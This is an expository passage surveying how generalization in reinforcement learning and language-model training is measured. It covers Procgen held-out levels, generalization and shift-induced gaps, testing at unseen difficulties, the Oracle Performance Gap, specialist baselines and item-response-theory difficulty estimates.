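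Later results suggest that the number of levels needed depends on the agent as well as the game. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) kept to 200 easy levels but doubled the network's width and had it process the last 16 frames as a sequence instead of seeing only one. The median test score rose from 0.44 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible. These gains came with a method that explores more effectively than PPO, and PPO did not benefit in the same way from a smaller version of the new network. Progress has also been uneven across games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest in the suite for generalization, with methods for years doing only slightly better than random movement.

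### What a held-out score estimates

If the test levels are random draws from $p(c)$, an agent's average return on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected return over everything the generator can produce. For $n$ independent levels, with returns $G_1,\dots,G_n$ whose standard deviation is $\sigma$,

$$\bar G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

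This holds regardless of what the network has learned or how it works. If an agent solves 80% of 10,000 random CoinRun levels, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/10{,}000}$, or 0.4 percentage points, so its true success rate is probably within a point of 80%. The same calculation on the training levels would not give a valid estimate for new levels, because the optimizer has fitted the weights to the training levels.

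An out-of-distribution test can have just as small a standard error for its own kind of level, but its score is harder to compare with the agent's score on the training levels. When the test levels come from the training distribution, the only systematic difference between the two sets is that the agent trained on one of them, so a large gap in scores is a sign of overfitting. The drop that Cho and colleagues found in larger mazes is harder to interpret because the size of the mazes changed too.

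The precision of a test score depends on the number of different levels, and repeating the same hundred levels many times is a poor substitute for testing on more of them. Procgen picks a new random subset of test levels each time unless the researcher fixes the choice. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared two network designs on new Heist levels using three different draws. The p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference looked significant depended on the draw.

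### Skills that training did not teach

Kirk and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to produce correct behaviour for values entirely absent from training. An agent would also need something like prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how levels vary, or the ability to adapt during the test. If an agent without any of these fails, the failure may be weak evidence of how well it learned what training made available.

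Sometimes the training levels do not determine what the right behaviour is. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this was a failure depends on which the designer wanted.

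*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from navigation. In its gridworld, patches of moss tend to lie near the goal and lava far from it. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so the best policy is to follow the moss. The same simulator can produce levels with the opposite pattern, where following the moss leads away from the goal. An agent that failed on those levels would be doing what it learned in training.

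This argument is weaker for mazes that are merely larger, since the aim is the same and the left-hand rule still works. But an agent trained on small mazes may have little incentive to learn such a rule, because a cruder method does just as well on them.

### Small gaps and low scores

Let $V_i^\pi$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $i$. Garcin and colleagues write the generalization gap as

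$$\text{GenGap}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{i\in X_{\text{train}}}V_i^\pi-\frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{i\in X_{\text{test}}}V_i^\pi$$

A small gap can come from doing badly on both the training and test sets, though researchers often read it as a good result. As Kirk and colleagues note, an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Keshari's CoinRun agents had a gap of 0.02 on a ten-point scale but solved only 57% of new levels, compared with 33% for random actions.

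The gap can also shrink because the training score falls. With the basic network, the CoinRun gap fell from 32.7 points at 100 training levels to 1.7 at 16,000, and a lower training score accounted for about a third of that change. With the deeper network, almost all of the reduction came from better results on new levels.

A change in how the agent picks its actions can have the same effect. Keshari tested agents for the Procgen game Miner both by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The second method cut the gap from 1.55 to 0.61, but it also cut the score on new levels from 5.93 to 0.60, below the 1.17 from purely random actions. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps and their action probabilities were still quite spread out, so the choice probably matters less for a well-trained policy. But Keshari found eleven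 published Procgen codebases that test on new levels, and nine of them made no explicit choice between the two methods in their test code.

Garcin and colleagues give a theoretical reason for keeping the gap separate from the score. They use an upper bound from earlier work,

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ is the width of the range in which returns can fall. $I(L;\pi)$ is the mutual information between the policy and the levels, which is high if the agent recognizes each training level and plays a solution specific to it. More training levels or less recognition will lower this ceiling on the gap, but neither guarantees a higher score.

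They tested this on Procgen with 200 training levels per game. When the agent practised all levels equally often, a simple classifier correctly identified the current level from the agent's internal state 49% of the time. When the researchers favoured levels that were hard to recognize, the figure fell to 19%. This method reduced the gap more than any other sampling method they tried, but it also had the worst scores on new levels. They point out that destroying all the information in the training data would bring the gap to zero and leave the agent equally bad on training and new levels.

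In Miner, they traced the problem to the mixture of training levels. Some agents practised all levels equally, while others spent more time on those where their predictions of their own return were least accurate. As the researchers added training levels, the gap shrank for both groups. For the agents that practised equally, this was because scores on new levels rose. For the others, it was because scores on the training levels fell. Garcin and colleagues measure this effect with what they call the shift-induced gap:

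$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi)=\sum_{i\in\Lambda}P_\Lambda(i)\,V_i^\pi-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}V_i^\pi$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the pool of levels used in training and $P_\Lambda(i)$ is how often the agent practises level $i$. The first term weights each level by practice, and the second weights the original training levels equally. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its practice on five levels out of ten, and scores 0.9 on those and 0.3 on the rest. Its average is 0.84 when weighted by practice but 0.6 when all levels count equally, so the shift-induced gap is 0.24. If it scores 0.55 on new levels, its generalization gap is only 0.05, which looks good. In Miner, the shift-induced gap accounted for the whole shortfall in training scores, within measurement error.

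Methods that generate new training levels can go wrong in the same way. In the moss-and-lava gridworld, several established methods had small generalization gaps but did poorly on both training and new levels, because the levels they generated often lacked the pattern of moss and lava. Garcin and colleagues' method, DRED, learns a model of the original 512 training levels and generates others like them. Agents trained with DRED earned 1.2 times the return of the next-best method on new levels.

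Reporting the two scores alongside the gap avoids most of these misreadings. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by their test scores and using the gap as a secondary measure, for example to choose between methods that score about the same. Keshari would also report the score of a random policy on both sets of levels, which takes only minutes to measure. In Heist, after 25 million training steps, Keshari's agents scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones. A random policy scored 3.15 on the same new levels, so the agents showed no sign of skill there. Without the random policy's score, the drop could be mistaken for a partial loss of skill.

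### Levels of the same difficulty

Even a high test score with a small gap between training and test doesn't show how well an agent would do on harder levels than those in training. Each CoinRun level has a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects its length, height and number of obstacles. The generator picks the difficulty at random in the same way for training and test levels, so every difficulty in the test also occurs in training. Procgen's easy and hard settings each cover a wide range of difficulty, but the standard protocols use the same setting for training and test levels. OpenAI knew that difficulty could matter, since its announcement of CoinRun mentions earlier agents that did poorly at difficulty settings they hadn't trained on.

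DRED's results illustrate what such a test can miss. On levels with nine times the area of the training levels, DRED agents solved three times as many as agents trained with the next-best method. DRED also came first on the ordinary held-out test, but that result gave little indication of so large a lead.

Training and test levels share other properties besides difficulty. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to run right scores as well as one that has learned to look for coins. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, agents that were competent on ordinary levels generally ignored it and ran to the end. Testing on ordinary levels, however many, would not have revealed this problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it.

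Defenders can accept these objections and reply that they limit what a score shows without making the test faulty. A CoinRun score is evidence that an agent will do about as well on further levels from the same generator, even if it fails on longer levels. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues similarly that what a designer of benchmarks for language-model agents should hold out depends on how general the agent is meant to be. Many of the 17 benchmarks it examines had no held-out test set. Kirk and colleagues want testing on held-out levels to become standard throughout reinforcement learning, but they concede that when training covers the generator's full range, the test shows little more than that the agent has not memorized its training levels.

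The reply is sound as long as researchers keep to the narrower claim, but they sometimes want to claim more. Cobbe and colleagues expected many insights from Procgen to apply in more complex settings, which no test on Procgen levels could confirm. For language models, even the narrower use of held-out tests is disputed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* argues that held-out questions no longer distinguish between methods, because the Oracle Performance Gap, the difference in score between a model trained on the training set and one trained on the test questions, is close to zero.

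## The case for testing at difficulties absent from training

Suppose an agent solves 90% of levels at the difficulties it trained on and 30% of levels at any other difficulty. If 80% of the test levels are at difficulties it trained on, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% on the test. The generalization gap is then 12 points, which could seem modest. If none of the test levels are at those difficulties, the same agent scores 30% and the gap is 60 points.

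### How overlap shrinks the gap

Let $o$ be the overlap in difficulty, $a$ the agent's score at the difficulties it trained on and $b$ its score at the others. The test score is $o\,a+(1-o)\,b$, so

$$\text{measured gap}=a-\big[o\,a+(1-o)\,b\big]=(1-o)(a-b)$$

The true gap between familiar and unfamiliar difficulties is $a-b$, but the measured gap is only $(1-o)(a-b)$. When the overlap $o$ is 1, as in the standard Procgen protocols, the measured gap is zero even if the agent would fail every level at an unfamiliar difficulty.

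The overlap between training and test difficulties can also change which of two agents scores higher. If one agent solves 90% of levels at familiar difficulties and 30% at unfamiliar ones, and another solves 85% and 60%, then the first scores 84% and the second 82.5% on a test where 90% of levels are at familiar difficulties. With no overlap, they score 30% and 60%. The second agent scores higher whenever the overlap is below about 86%.

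The formula assumes that the agent does as well on new levels of a familiar difficulty as on its training levels. If the agent has partly memorized the training levels and scores $m$ points lower on new levels of the same difficulty, the measured gap becomes $o\,m+(1-o)(a-b)$. With no overlap the gap is still $a-b$, but an ordinary held-out test would also have revealed $m$ points of it. A researcher therefore needs both tests to isolate the effect of difficulty.

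Reporting a separate score for each difficulty would also avoid averaging familiar and unfamiliar difficulties together, provided that the test has enough levels at unfamiliar difficulties. In a test of 400 levels with 95% overlap, only 20 levels have an unfamiliar difficulty, and the standard error of a 30% score on them is about 10 percentage points. With no overlap, all 400 levels have an unfamiliar difficulty, and the standard error is 2.3 points. If the agent trained at every difficulty, however, no way of reporting the results will show how it handles an unfamiliar one, so the designer has to keep some difficulties out of training.

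### Early experiments

Researchers began to vary difficulty between training and testing in 2018. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) introduced level generators for four arcade games, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. A higher setting adds enemies or objects to collect and makes the layout more complex. Some agents trained at one fixed setting. For others, the setting started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The researchers then tested the agents on 30 levels at difficulty 0.5 and 30 at difficulty 1.

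In Boulderdash, a game about collecting gems under falling boulders, the agents trained with adjustable difficulty never got past 0.2, so both test difficulties were new to them. At difficulty 0.5 they averaged 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for agents trained at difficulty 1 and 6.3 for random actions. At difficulty 1 they averaged 4.9, compared with 8.3 for the agents trained there and 3.7 for random actions. Their advantage over random actions was about two-thirds of the other agents' advantage at difficulty 0.5, but only about a quarter of it at difficulty 1.

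In Zelda, a game of mazes and monsters, agents trained at difficulty 0.5 earned 78% of the highest possible score at that difficulty but only 58% at difficulty 1, even though their average score rose from 3.45 to 4.00. Players earn points for killing enemies, and the harder levels have more of them, so the highest possible score rises from 4.40 to 6.87. Comparing performance across difficulties therefore requires a score that means the same thing at each one.

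Agents can fail on new levels even when they have trained on levels of similar difficulty. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents with the adjustable setting reached difficulty 1 and won 57% of the test levels at that difficulty. Justesen and colleagues considered those levels about as hard as the five human-designed levels, yet the agents won none of the five. One of the five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers could not fully explain the failures on the other four.

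Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made test conditions absent from training part of a general test procedure. They varied physical properties such as mass and friction in six simulated control tasks. Each task had a fixed version with default values, a random version with values drawn from a range around the default, and an extreme version with values outside that range. For the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, friction was 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

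An agent's interpolation score is its success rate when it both trains and tests on the random version. Its extrapolation score combines the three cases in which testing goes beyond training: from fixed to random, from fixed to extreme and from random to extreme. Packer and colleagues multiply the three success rates and take the cube root, so one very low rate pulls the whole score down. Agents trained with PPO had these success rates:

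| Task | Fixed version (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| MountainCar | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Average of all six tasks | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

HalfCheetah is the clearest example of what an in-distribution test can miss. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time under familiar physics would have seemed finished if it had been tested only there. The ranking of methods also changed between interpolation and extrapolation. A version of PPO that concentrates on the worst tenth of its training attempts had the best average interpolation score, 85% against 77% for a standard algorithm called A2C. But A2C had the best extrapolation score, 64% against 59%, although that difference is within the spread between runs.

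The extrapolation scores do not estimate how often these agents would fail in practice, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. In two of the three cases, agents train on a single setting, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of variety in training.

Settings outside the training range can be easier than those inside it. In MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, agents did better in extrapolation than in interpolation. The researchers attribute this to the extreme settings, many of which combine a light car with a strong push and so make the hill easy to climb.

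### Whether the test is fair

Kirk and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect correct behaviour for values absent from training, and their objection applies to all these experiments. Packer and colleagues argue, however, that a deployed system will meet unusual conditions whether or not its training covered them. Their random version represents the conditions in which collecting training data is practical, and their extreme version represents rare cases that the agent must still handle.

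Skills learned on easier tasks can also carry over to harder ones. A pupil who has learned long division with small numbers can divide large ones because the procedure is the same. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this example and proves a bound on an agent's performance when its starting states in the test are entirely different from those in training. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's internal model of the task does not depend on its position or its distance from the goal, so it also works on longer tasks than any in training. The result covers agents that have a suitable internal model, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce one.

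Agents can still score well when tested beyond their training range. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) describes a task in which a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the numbers that describe the arm's starting state, so that the test range contained the training range and extended far beyond it. Agents trained on 100 random seeds had an average return of −49.7 without the multiplier, −51.4 with a multiplier of 10 and −58.9 with a multiplier of 100. An agent trained on a single seed had a return of −101.1 even without the multiplier. In this task, the number of training seeds affected the return much more than a tenfold wider range of starting states did. Zhang and colleagues mention that the same test could use ranges that don't overlap.

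Some later designs test at difficulties absent from training. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) trained agents to cross a grid with randomly placed lava controlled by a difficulty parameter. The first experiments trained the agents at difficulty 0.35 and tested them at 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, so one of the four test difficulties had occurred in training. The test levels also ran from top to bottom instead of from side to side, which made them unfamiliar even at 0.35. To measure the generalization gap better, Zhao dropped the rotation in later experiments and trained at 0.4, which none of the tests used. Two of the test difficulties, 0.35 and 0.45, were still close to 0.4, so the shift in those tests was quite mild.

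*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state exactly which environments they use for training and evaluation, and ideally keep the two sets separate. *Tape* (2026) applies this idea to the hidden rules that determine what happens next. The test rules always come from a separate set, while the kinds of observations and the available actions stay the same. Researchers can also make the test tasks longer. *Tape* warns that comparisons of this kind often use too few training runs and test tasks, which makes the rankings unstable.

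### Training on the test questions

For language models, the best-known argument against ordinary held-out tests comes from *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which Zihan Chen, Yiming Zhang and colleagues posted in October 2025 and published at a computational linguistics conference in 2026. If $P_{\text{train}}$ is the test accuracy of a model trained on the training questions, and $P_{\text{oracle}}$ that of the oracle model, which trained on the test questions, the Oracle Performance Gap is

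$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{oracle}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The ordinary generalization gap compares one model's scores on two sets of questions, whereas the Oracle Performance Gap compares two models' scores on the same questions. A difference in difficulty between the training and test sets therefore does not by itself create an Oracle Performance Gap.

Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, on four benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems) and HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams). The last column below, calculated here from their scores, shows the improvement over the untrained model as a percentage of the oracle's improvement.

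| Benchmark and model size | Before training (%) | Trained on training set (%) | Oracle (%) | OPG (%) | Share of oracle's improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 | 100 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 | 101 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 | 81 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 96 |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 | 97 |
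| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 | 98 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. The advantage also stayed below 2% with another reinforcement learning algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, on three other reasoning benchmarks, and under different training and sampling settings.

Supervised fine-tuning gave much larger gaps, up to 36%. On MATH with the 7B model, the gap was 34.58%, with the ordinary model scoring 42.00% and the oracle 64.20%. This ordinary model had trained on worked solutions written by a teacher model. Another model, trained only on questions and final answers, scored 23.60%, and using it instead would have raised the gap to 63%.

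This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning made the models worse. The untrained 7B model scored 68.80% on MATH, higher than even the fine-tuned oracle. On all four benchmarks and at both sizes, the models fine-tuned on worked solutions scored below the untrained ones. The large gaps therefore reflect differences in how much fine-tuning harmed each model, and provide little evidence about how well successful fine-tuning generalizes.

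### What a near-zero gap can mean

Chen and colleagues take a gap near zero as a sign that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to distinguish real generalization from pattern matching. Another possible explanation is that training added very little. On MATH, the 3B model improved only from 62.20% to 64.62%. Even if the ordinary model had learned nothing, the Oracle Performance Gap would have been just 3.7%.

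The HeadQA results rule this out as a general explanation. The 7B model gained 23 points from the training questions, only 0.4 points less than the oracle. A model trained on a tenth of those questions achieved most of this gain, scoring 72.94%. This suggests that the training taught something useful across all the questions, perhaps a better way of working through multiple-choice answers, more than it taught particular medical facts.

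The improvement is worth reporting alongside the gap. On GSM8K, the 3B model missed about a fifth of the oracle's improvement, even though its gap was only 1.07%. Keshari observes that it is hard to say what a generalization gap measures without a reference point. The Oracle Performance Gap uses the oracle as one reference point, and the untrained model is a useful second one.

The oracle may also be a weak standard. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. The oracle made five attempts at each question per pass, for up to five passes, and the 7B version still failed about a quarter of the MATH test. A gap near zero means that practice on the test questions was no better than practice on similar ones, not that the ordinary model had reached the highest possible score.

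A gap near zero is what good generalization within a distribution would produce. The result supports the claim that these benchmarks cannot show much further progress in that kind of generalization, but it is not evidence that the models have failed to learn general skills. Determining whether they have failed requires a test on something different from the training questions.

### Changed topics and changed rules

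In one test of this kind, Chen and colleagues changed the subject matter. They converted 44,785 problems into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained a model on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster. They then sorted the remaining problems into five groups by distance from the training set and tested the model on 80 problems from each. In the nearest group, the 7B model scored 7.25 points higher than it had before this training. The gain shrank to 6.5, 5 and 1.25 points in the next three groups, and in the farthest group the trained model scored 2.5 points lower.

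The 3B model went from 2.25 points ahead to 3.75 behind. With 80 problems in a group, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, so it is uncertain whether training did harm in the farthest group. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that the benefit was local to the training topics.

Another test changed the rules of mathematics within a problem. For example, because 12 = 2² × 3, it normally has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 divisors. A changed problem told the model to add the two brackets, which gives 5, but the model still multiplied them. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on changed ones, while the 3B model's was 64.2% and 36.0%.

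Bad questions cannot explain most of this drop, since human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of 50 to be solvable. But Chen and colleagues do not report how the models scored on the changed problems before reinforcement learning, so the habit of falling back on the usual rule may come from the models' original training on text rather than from reinforcement learning.

### Five models, each trained at one difficulty

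Their test of difficulty used MATH problems sorted into five levels by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the kind of reasoning required (other measures of difficulty might sort them differently). They trained a separate model on each level and scored all five on all the levels. The 7B models had these accuracies:

| Trained on | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Average (%) |
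|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 78.6 |
| Level 2 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 79.6 |
| Level 3 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 56.5 | 79.8 |
| Level 4 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |
| Level 5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 64.0 | 80.1 |
| No further training | 95.5 | 87.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 77.1 |

The trained models' average scores differ by only 1.5 points, but their scores on Level 5 differ by 12. At each level, the model trained on that level beat the average of the other four, by 2.6 points at Level 1, 1.4 at Level 2, 3.6 at Level 3, 5.6 at Level 4 and 9.1 at Level 5. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overall average had concealed a gap that widens with difficulty, and they recommend that benchmarks report a score for each level. They also describe an asymmetry in which the model trained on Level 5 solved 94.5% of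 Level 1, while the model trained on Level 1 solved only 52% of Level 5.

The case for separate scores is convincing, but the asymmetry is doubtful for the 7B model. Before this training, the model already solved 95.5% of Level 1, the easiest problems, and 52% of Level 5, the hardest, so training on either level did nothing for the other. The model trained on Level 5 gained an average of 0.75 points on the other four levels, and the model trained on Level 1 gained an average of 1.5.

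The widening gap is also hard to interpret because these scores come from the training problems themselves, so each model's lead at its own level may partly reflect memorization. A second experiment used unseen problems, apparently 40 at each level, since the scores move in steps of 2.5 points. In that experiment, the 7B model trained on Level 5 solved 52.5% of the Level 5 problems, one more problem than the Level 1 model and the untrained model, which each solved 50%.

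The 3B results on unseen problems are the best evidence for the asymmetry. Training on Level 5 raised accuracy on Level 5 from 22.5% to 47.5%, while training on Level 1 raised it to 32.5%. On Level 3, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.5% after training on Level 5 but fell to 75% after training on Level 1. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the saved version of each model was chosen by its score on these same problems.

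Other work supports the claim that practice on easy problems often does little for hard ones. *POPE* (2026) reports that mixing easy problems into reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems sped up early progress, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems, even with 32 attempts at each, than a model trained on hard problems alone. The evidence for transfer from hard problems to easy ones is less consistent. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that transfer weakens as the difference in difficulty grows, whether the training problems are easier or harder than the test problems.

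The video model in *Wan-R1* transferred some skill to harder mazes. After reinforcement learning on easy mazes alone, it scored 97.0% on easy mazes and 57.2% on hard ones, a gap of about 40 points that a test on easy mazes would have missed. The version with supervised fine-tuning had a smaller gap, 34 points, but only because it scored so low on easy mazes (40.1%, compared with 6.0% on hard ones).

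## What a score gap between difficulties shows

The video model in *Wan-R1* was trained only on easy mazes and scored 40 points lower on hard ones. It may have learned something that works only on easy mazes. But the hard mazes may also be hard for any model, including one trained on them, in which case the drop is not evidence of a failure to generalize. Reporting a separate score for each difficulty does not show which explanation is right.

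### Comparing the agent with a specialist

The remedy is to train a second agent at the target difficulty and give both agents the same test, as *Rethinking RL Evaluation* does for the five levels of MATH. The second agent, a specialist, trains on other tasks of the target difficulty, unlike an oracle model, which trains on the test tasks themselves.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the score of an agent trained at difficulty $i$ on new tasks of difficulty $j$, with $E$ for easy and $H$ for hard. The drop in the easy-trained agent's score then splits into two parts:

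$$S_{EE}-S_{EH}=(S_{EE}-S_{HH})+(S_{HH}-S_{EH})$$

The first bracket estimates how much harder the hard tasks are, even for an agent that trained on them. The second is the transfer gap, or what the easy-trained agent lost by not training on hard tasks. Suppose three agents have these scores:

| Agent | Easy test (%) | Hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 20 |
| Trained on easy tasks | 90 | 50 |
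| Trained on hard tasks | 85 | 55 |

The easy-trained agent's score drops by 40 points, of which 35 are due to the difficulty of the tasks and 5 to poor transfer. If the specialist had scored 85% on the hard test and the easy-trained agent's scores were the same, 5 points would be due to difficulty and 35 to poor transfer.

As with the Oracle Performance Gap, the untrained agent's score is a useful second reference point. In the table, training on easy tasks raised the hard score by 30 points, or 86% of the specialist's 35-point improvement. If the specialist had scored 85%, the same 30 points would be only 46% of its improvement.

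In Justesen and colleagues' Boulderdash experiments, the average score of agents trained with adjustable difficulty fell by 6.9 points between difficulty 0.5 and difficulty 1. The score of agents trained at difficulty 1 fell by almost as much, 6.3 points, so most of the fall probably had little to do with a lack of training at difficulty 1. Comparing the two groups at difficulty 1 is safer, because a point may not mean the same thing at both difficulties. The agents trained at that difficulty led by 3.4 points there.

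### When the specialist is a poor standard

The comparison assumes that the specialist has learned most of what training at the target difficulty can teach. On hard tasks this is doubtful, because an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) gives an example from DELTA, its benchmark of generated programming problems. In one family of problems, adapted from the puzzle game Manufactoria, a model writes a program in an unfamiliar language that accepts robots whose coloured tape contains a given sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of these problems even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress.

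Sun and colleagues then tried a warm-up stage that rewarded a program for the share of test cases it passed, before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the finished model solved the whole family of problems. A specialist from the middle of that run would have scored close to zero. An agent trained on easier problems might also have scored zero, which would have made the transfer gap look negligible. On a harder family, the success rate stayed at zero even with the warm-up, so comparing an agent with a specialist trained this way would show nothing about transfer.

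A specialist can also do worse than an agent trained in a different environment. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) compare this to a tennis player who learns the strokes better indoors, without wind, and then wins outdoors. They built small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and added random noise to the transition probabilities, so the game sometimes jumped to a state the normal rules would not allow. They trained some agents with the noise and others without it, then tested both groups on the noisy games.

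In several of the 60 variants of the three games, the agents trained without noise scored higher. The effect also appeared without artificial noise. In Pac-Man, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts beat agents trained against teleporting ghosts when both faced teleporting ghosts. Most of these agents were very simple learners that kept a table of values for each state and action. They trained for 1,000 games, and their scores were averaged over 500 agents. Bono and colleagues report consistent results for the deep learning agent DQN in Pac-Man, but leave open how far the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning in general.

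By definition, no policy can outscore the best policy for the noisy game in that game. The specialists must therefore have fallen short of the best policy, probably because the noise made it harder to learn which actions were good. The result does not mean that training on the noise-free game produces a better policy than training on the noisy game ever could.

The agents' exploration supports a limited version of this explanation. Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried, and found that it was higher on average in the games where the specialist won. Practice without noise seems to help when it covers much the same situations as the test, but not when the noisy game leads the agent to situations it has never seen.

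In the score table, the indoor-training effect appears as a negative transfer gap. If the specialist scores 45% on the hard test, the formula gives a transfer gap of −5 points and a difficulty effect of 45 points, which is more than the whole drop. A better reference would be the highest hard-test score from any training set (easy, hard or mixed) with the same amount of training.

### Whose difficulty

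A maze's size is a natural measure of its difficulty. A designer might grade questions in ordinary language by school grade, answer length or an expert's rating, but a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, by Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues, therefore estimates difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

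$$P(r_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole record of right and wrong answers. If every model has answered every question, the resulting order is nearly the same as ranking the questions by the share of models that failed them, so the number of models probably matters more here than the formula.

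The records came from a public leaderboard and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets, including GSM8K, MATH and the multi-subject, multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions in each dataset by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins. As a check, they tested models from the newer Qwen3 family, which had not been used in the difficulty estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

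Most human measures of difficulty correlated only weakly with these estimates. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, but the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro. Questions from any one school grade were spread almost evenly over the bins. The parts of a split by grade can therefore overlap almost completely in difficulty for models, even though they don't overlap in human difficulty.

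A split that relies on judgement can still track difficulty for a model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Gemini assigned the MATH levels, and the model solved far more of Level 1 than of Level 5 before any further training. Scoring a model at each level before training it further is an easy way to check whether a proposed difficulty scale holds for that model.

For each of seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, Kordi and colleagues then trained a separate copy on each bin and tested it on the other nine. Gains were largest in bins close to the training bin and shrank with distance. In distant bins, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest questions did well on slightly harder ones but worse from about the middle of the scale. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made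 models worse at easy ones. But models gained almost nothing in any bin of ARC, a set of school science questions, and on GSM8K the Qwen models transferred moderately well while the Llama models mostly did not.

Part of this evidence can distinguish poor transfer from hard tests. All the models faced the same questions in any given bin, so if a model trained on a neighbouring bin gains more there than one trained on a distant bin, the difficulty of the test cannot explain the difference. But Kordi and colleagues did not test models on new questions from their own training bin, so there is no specialist's score to compare with the others. Some bins were also small. MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so a score of 50% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

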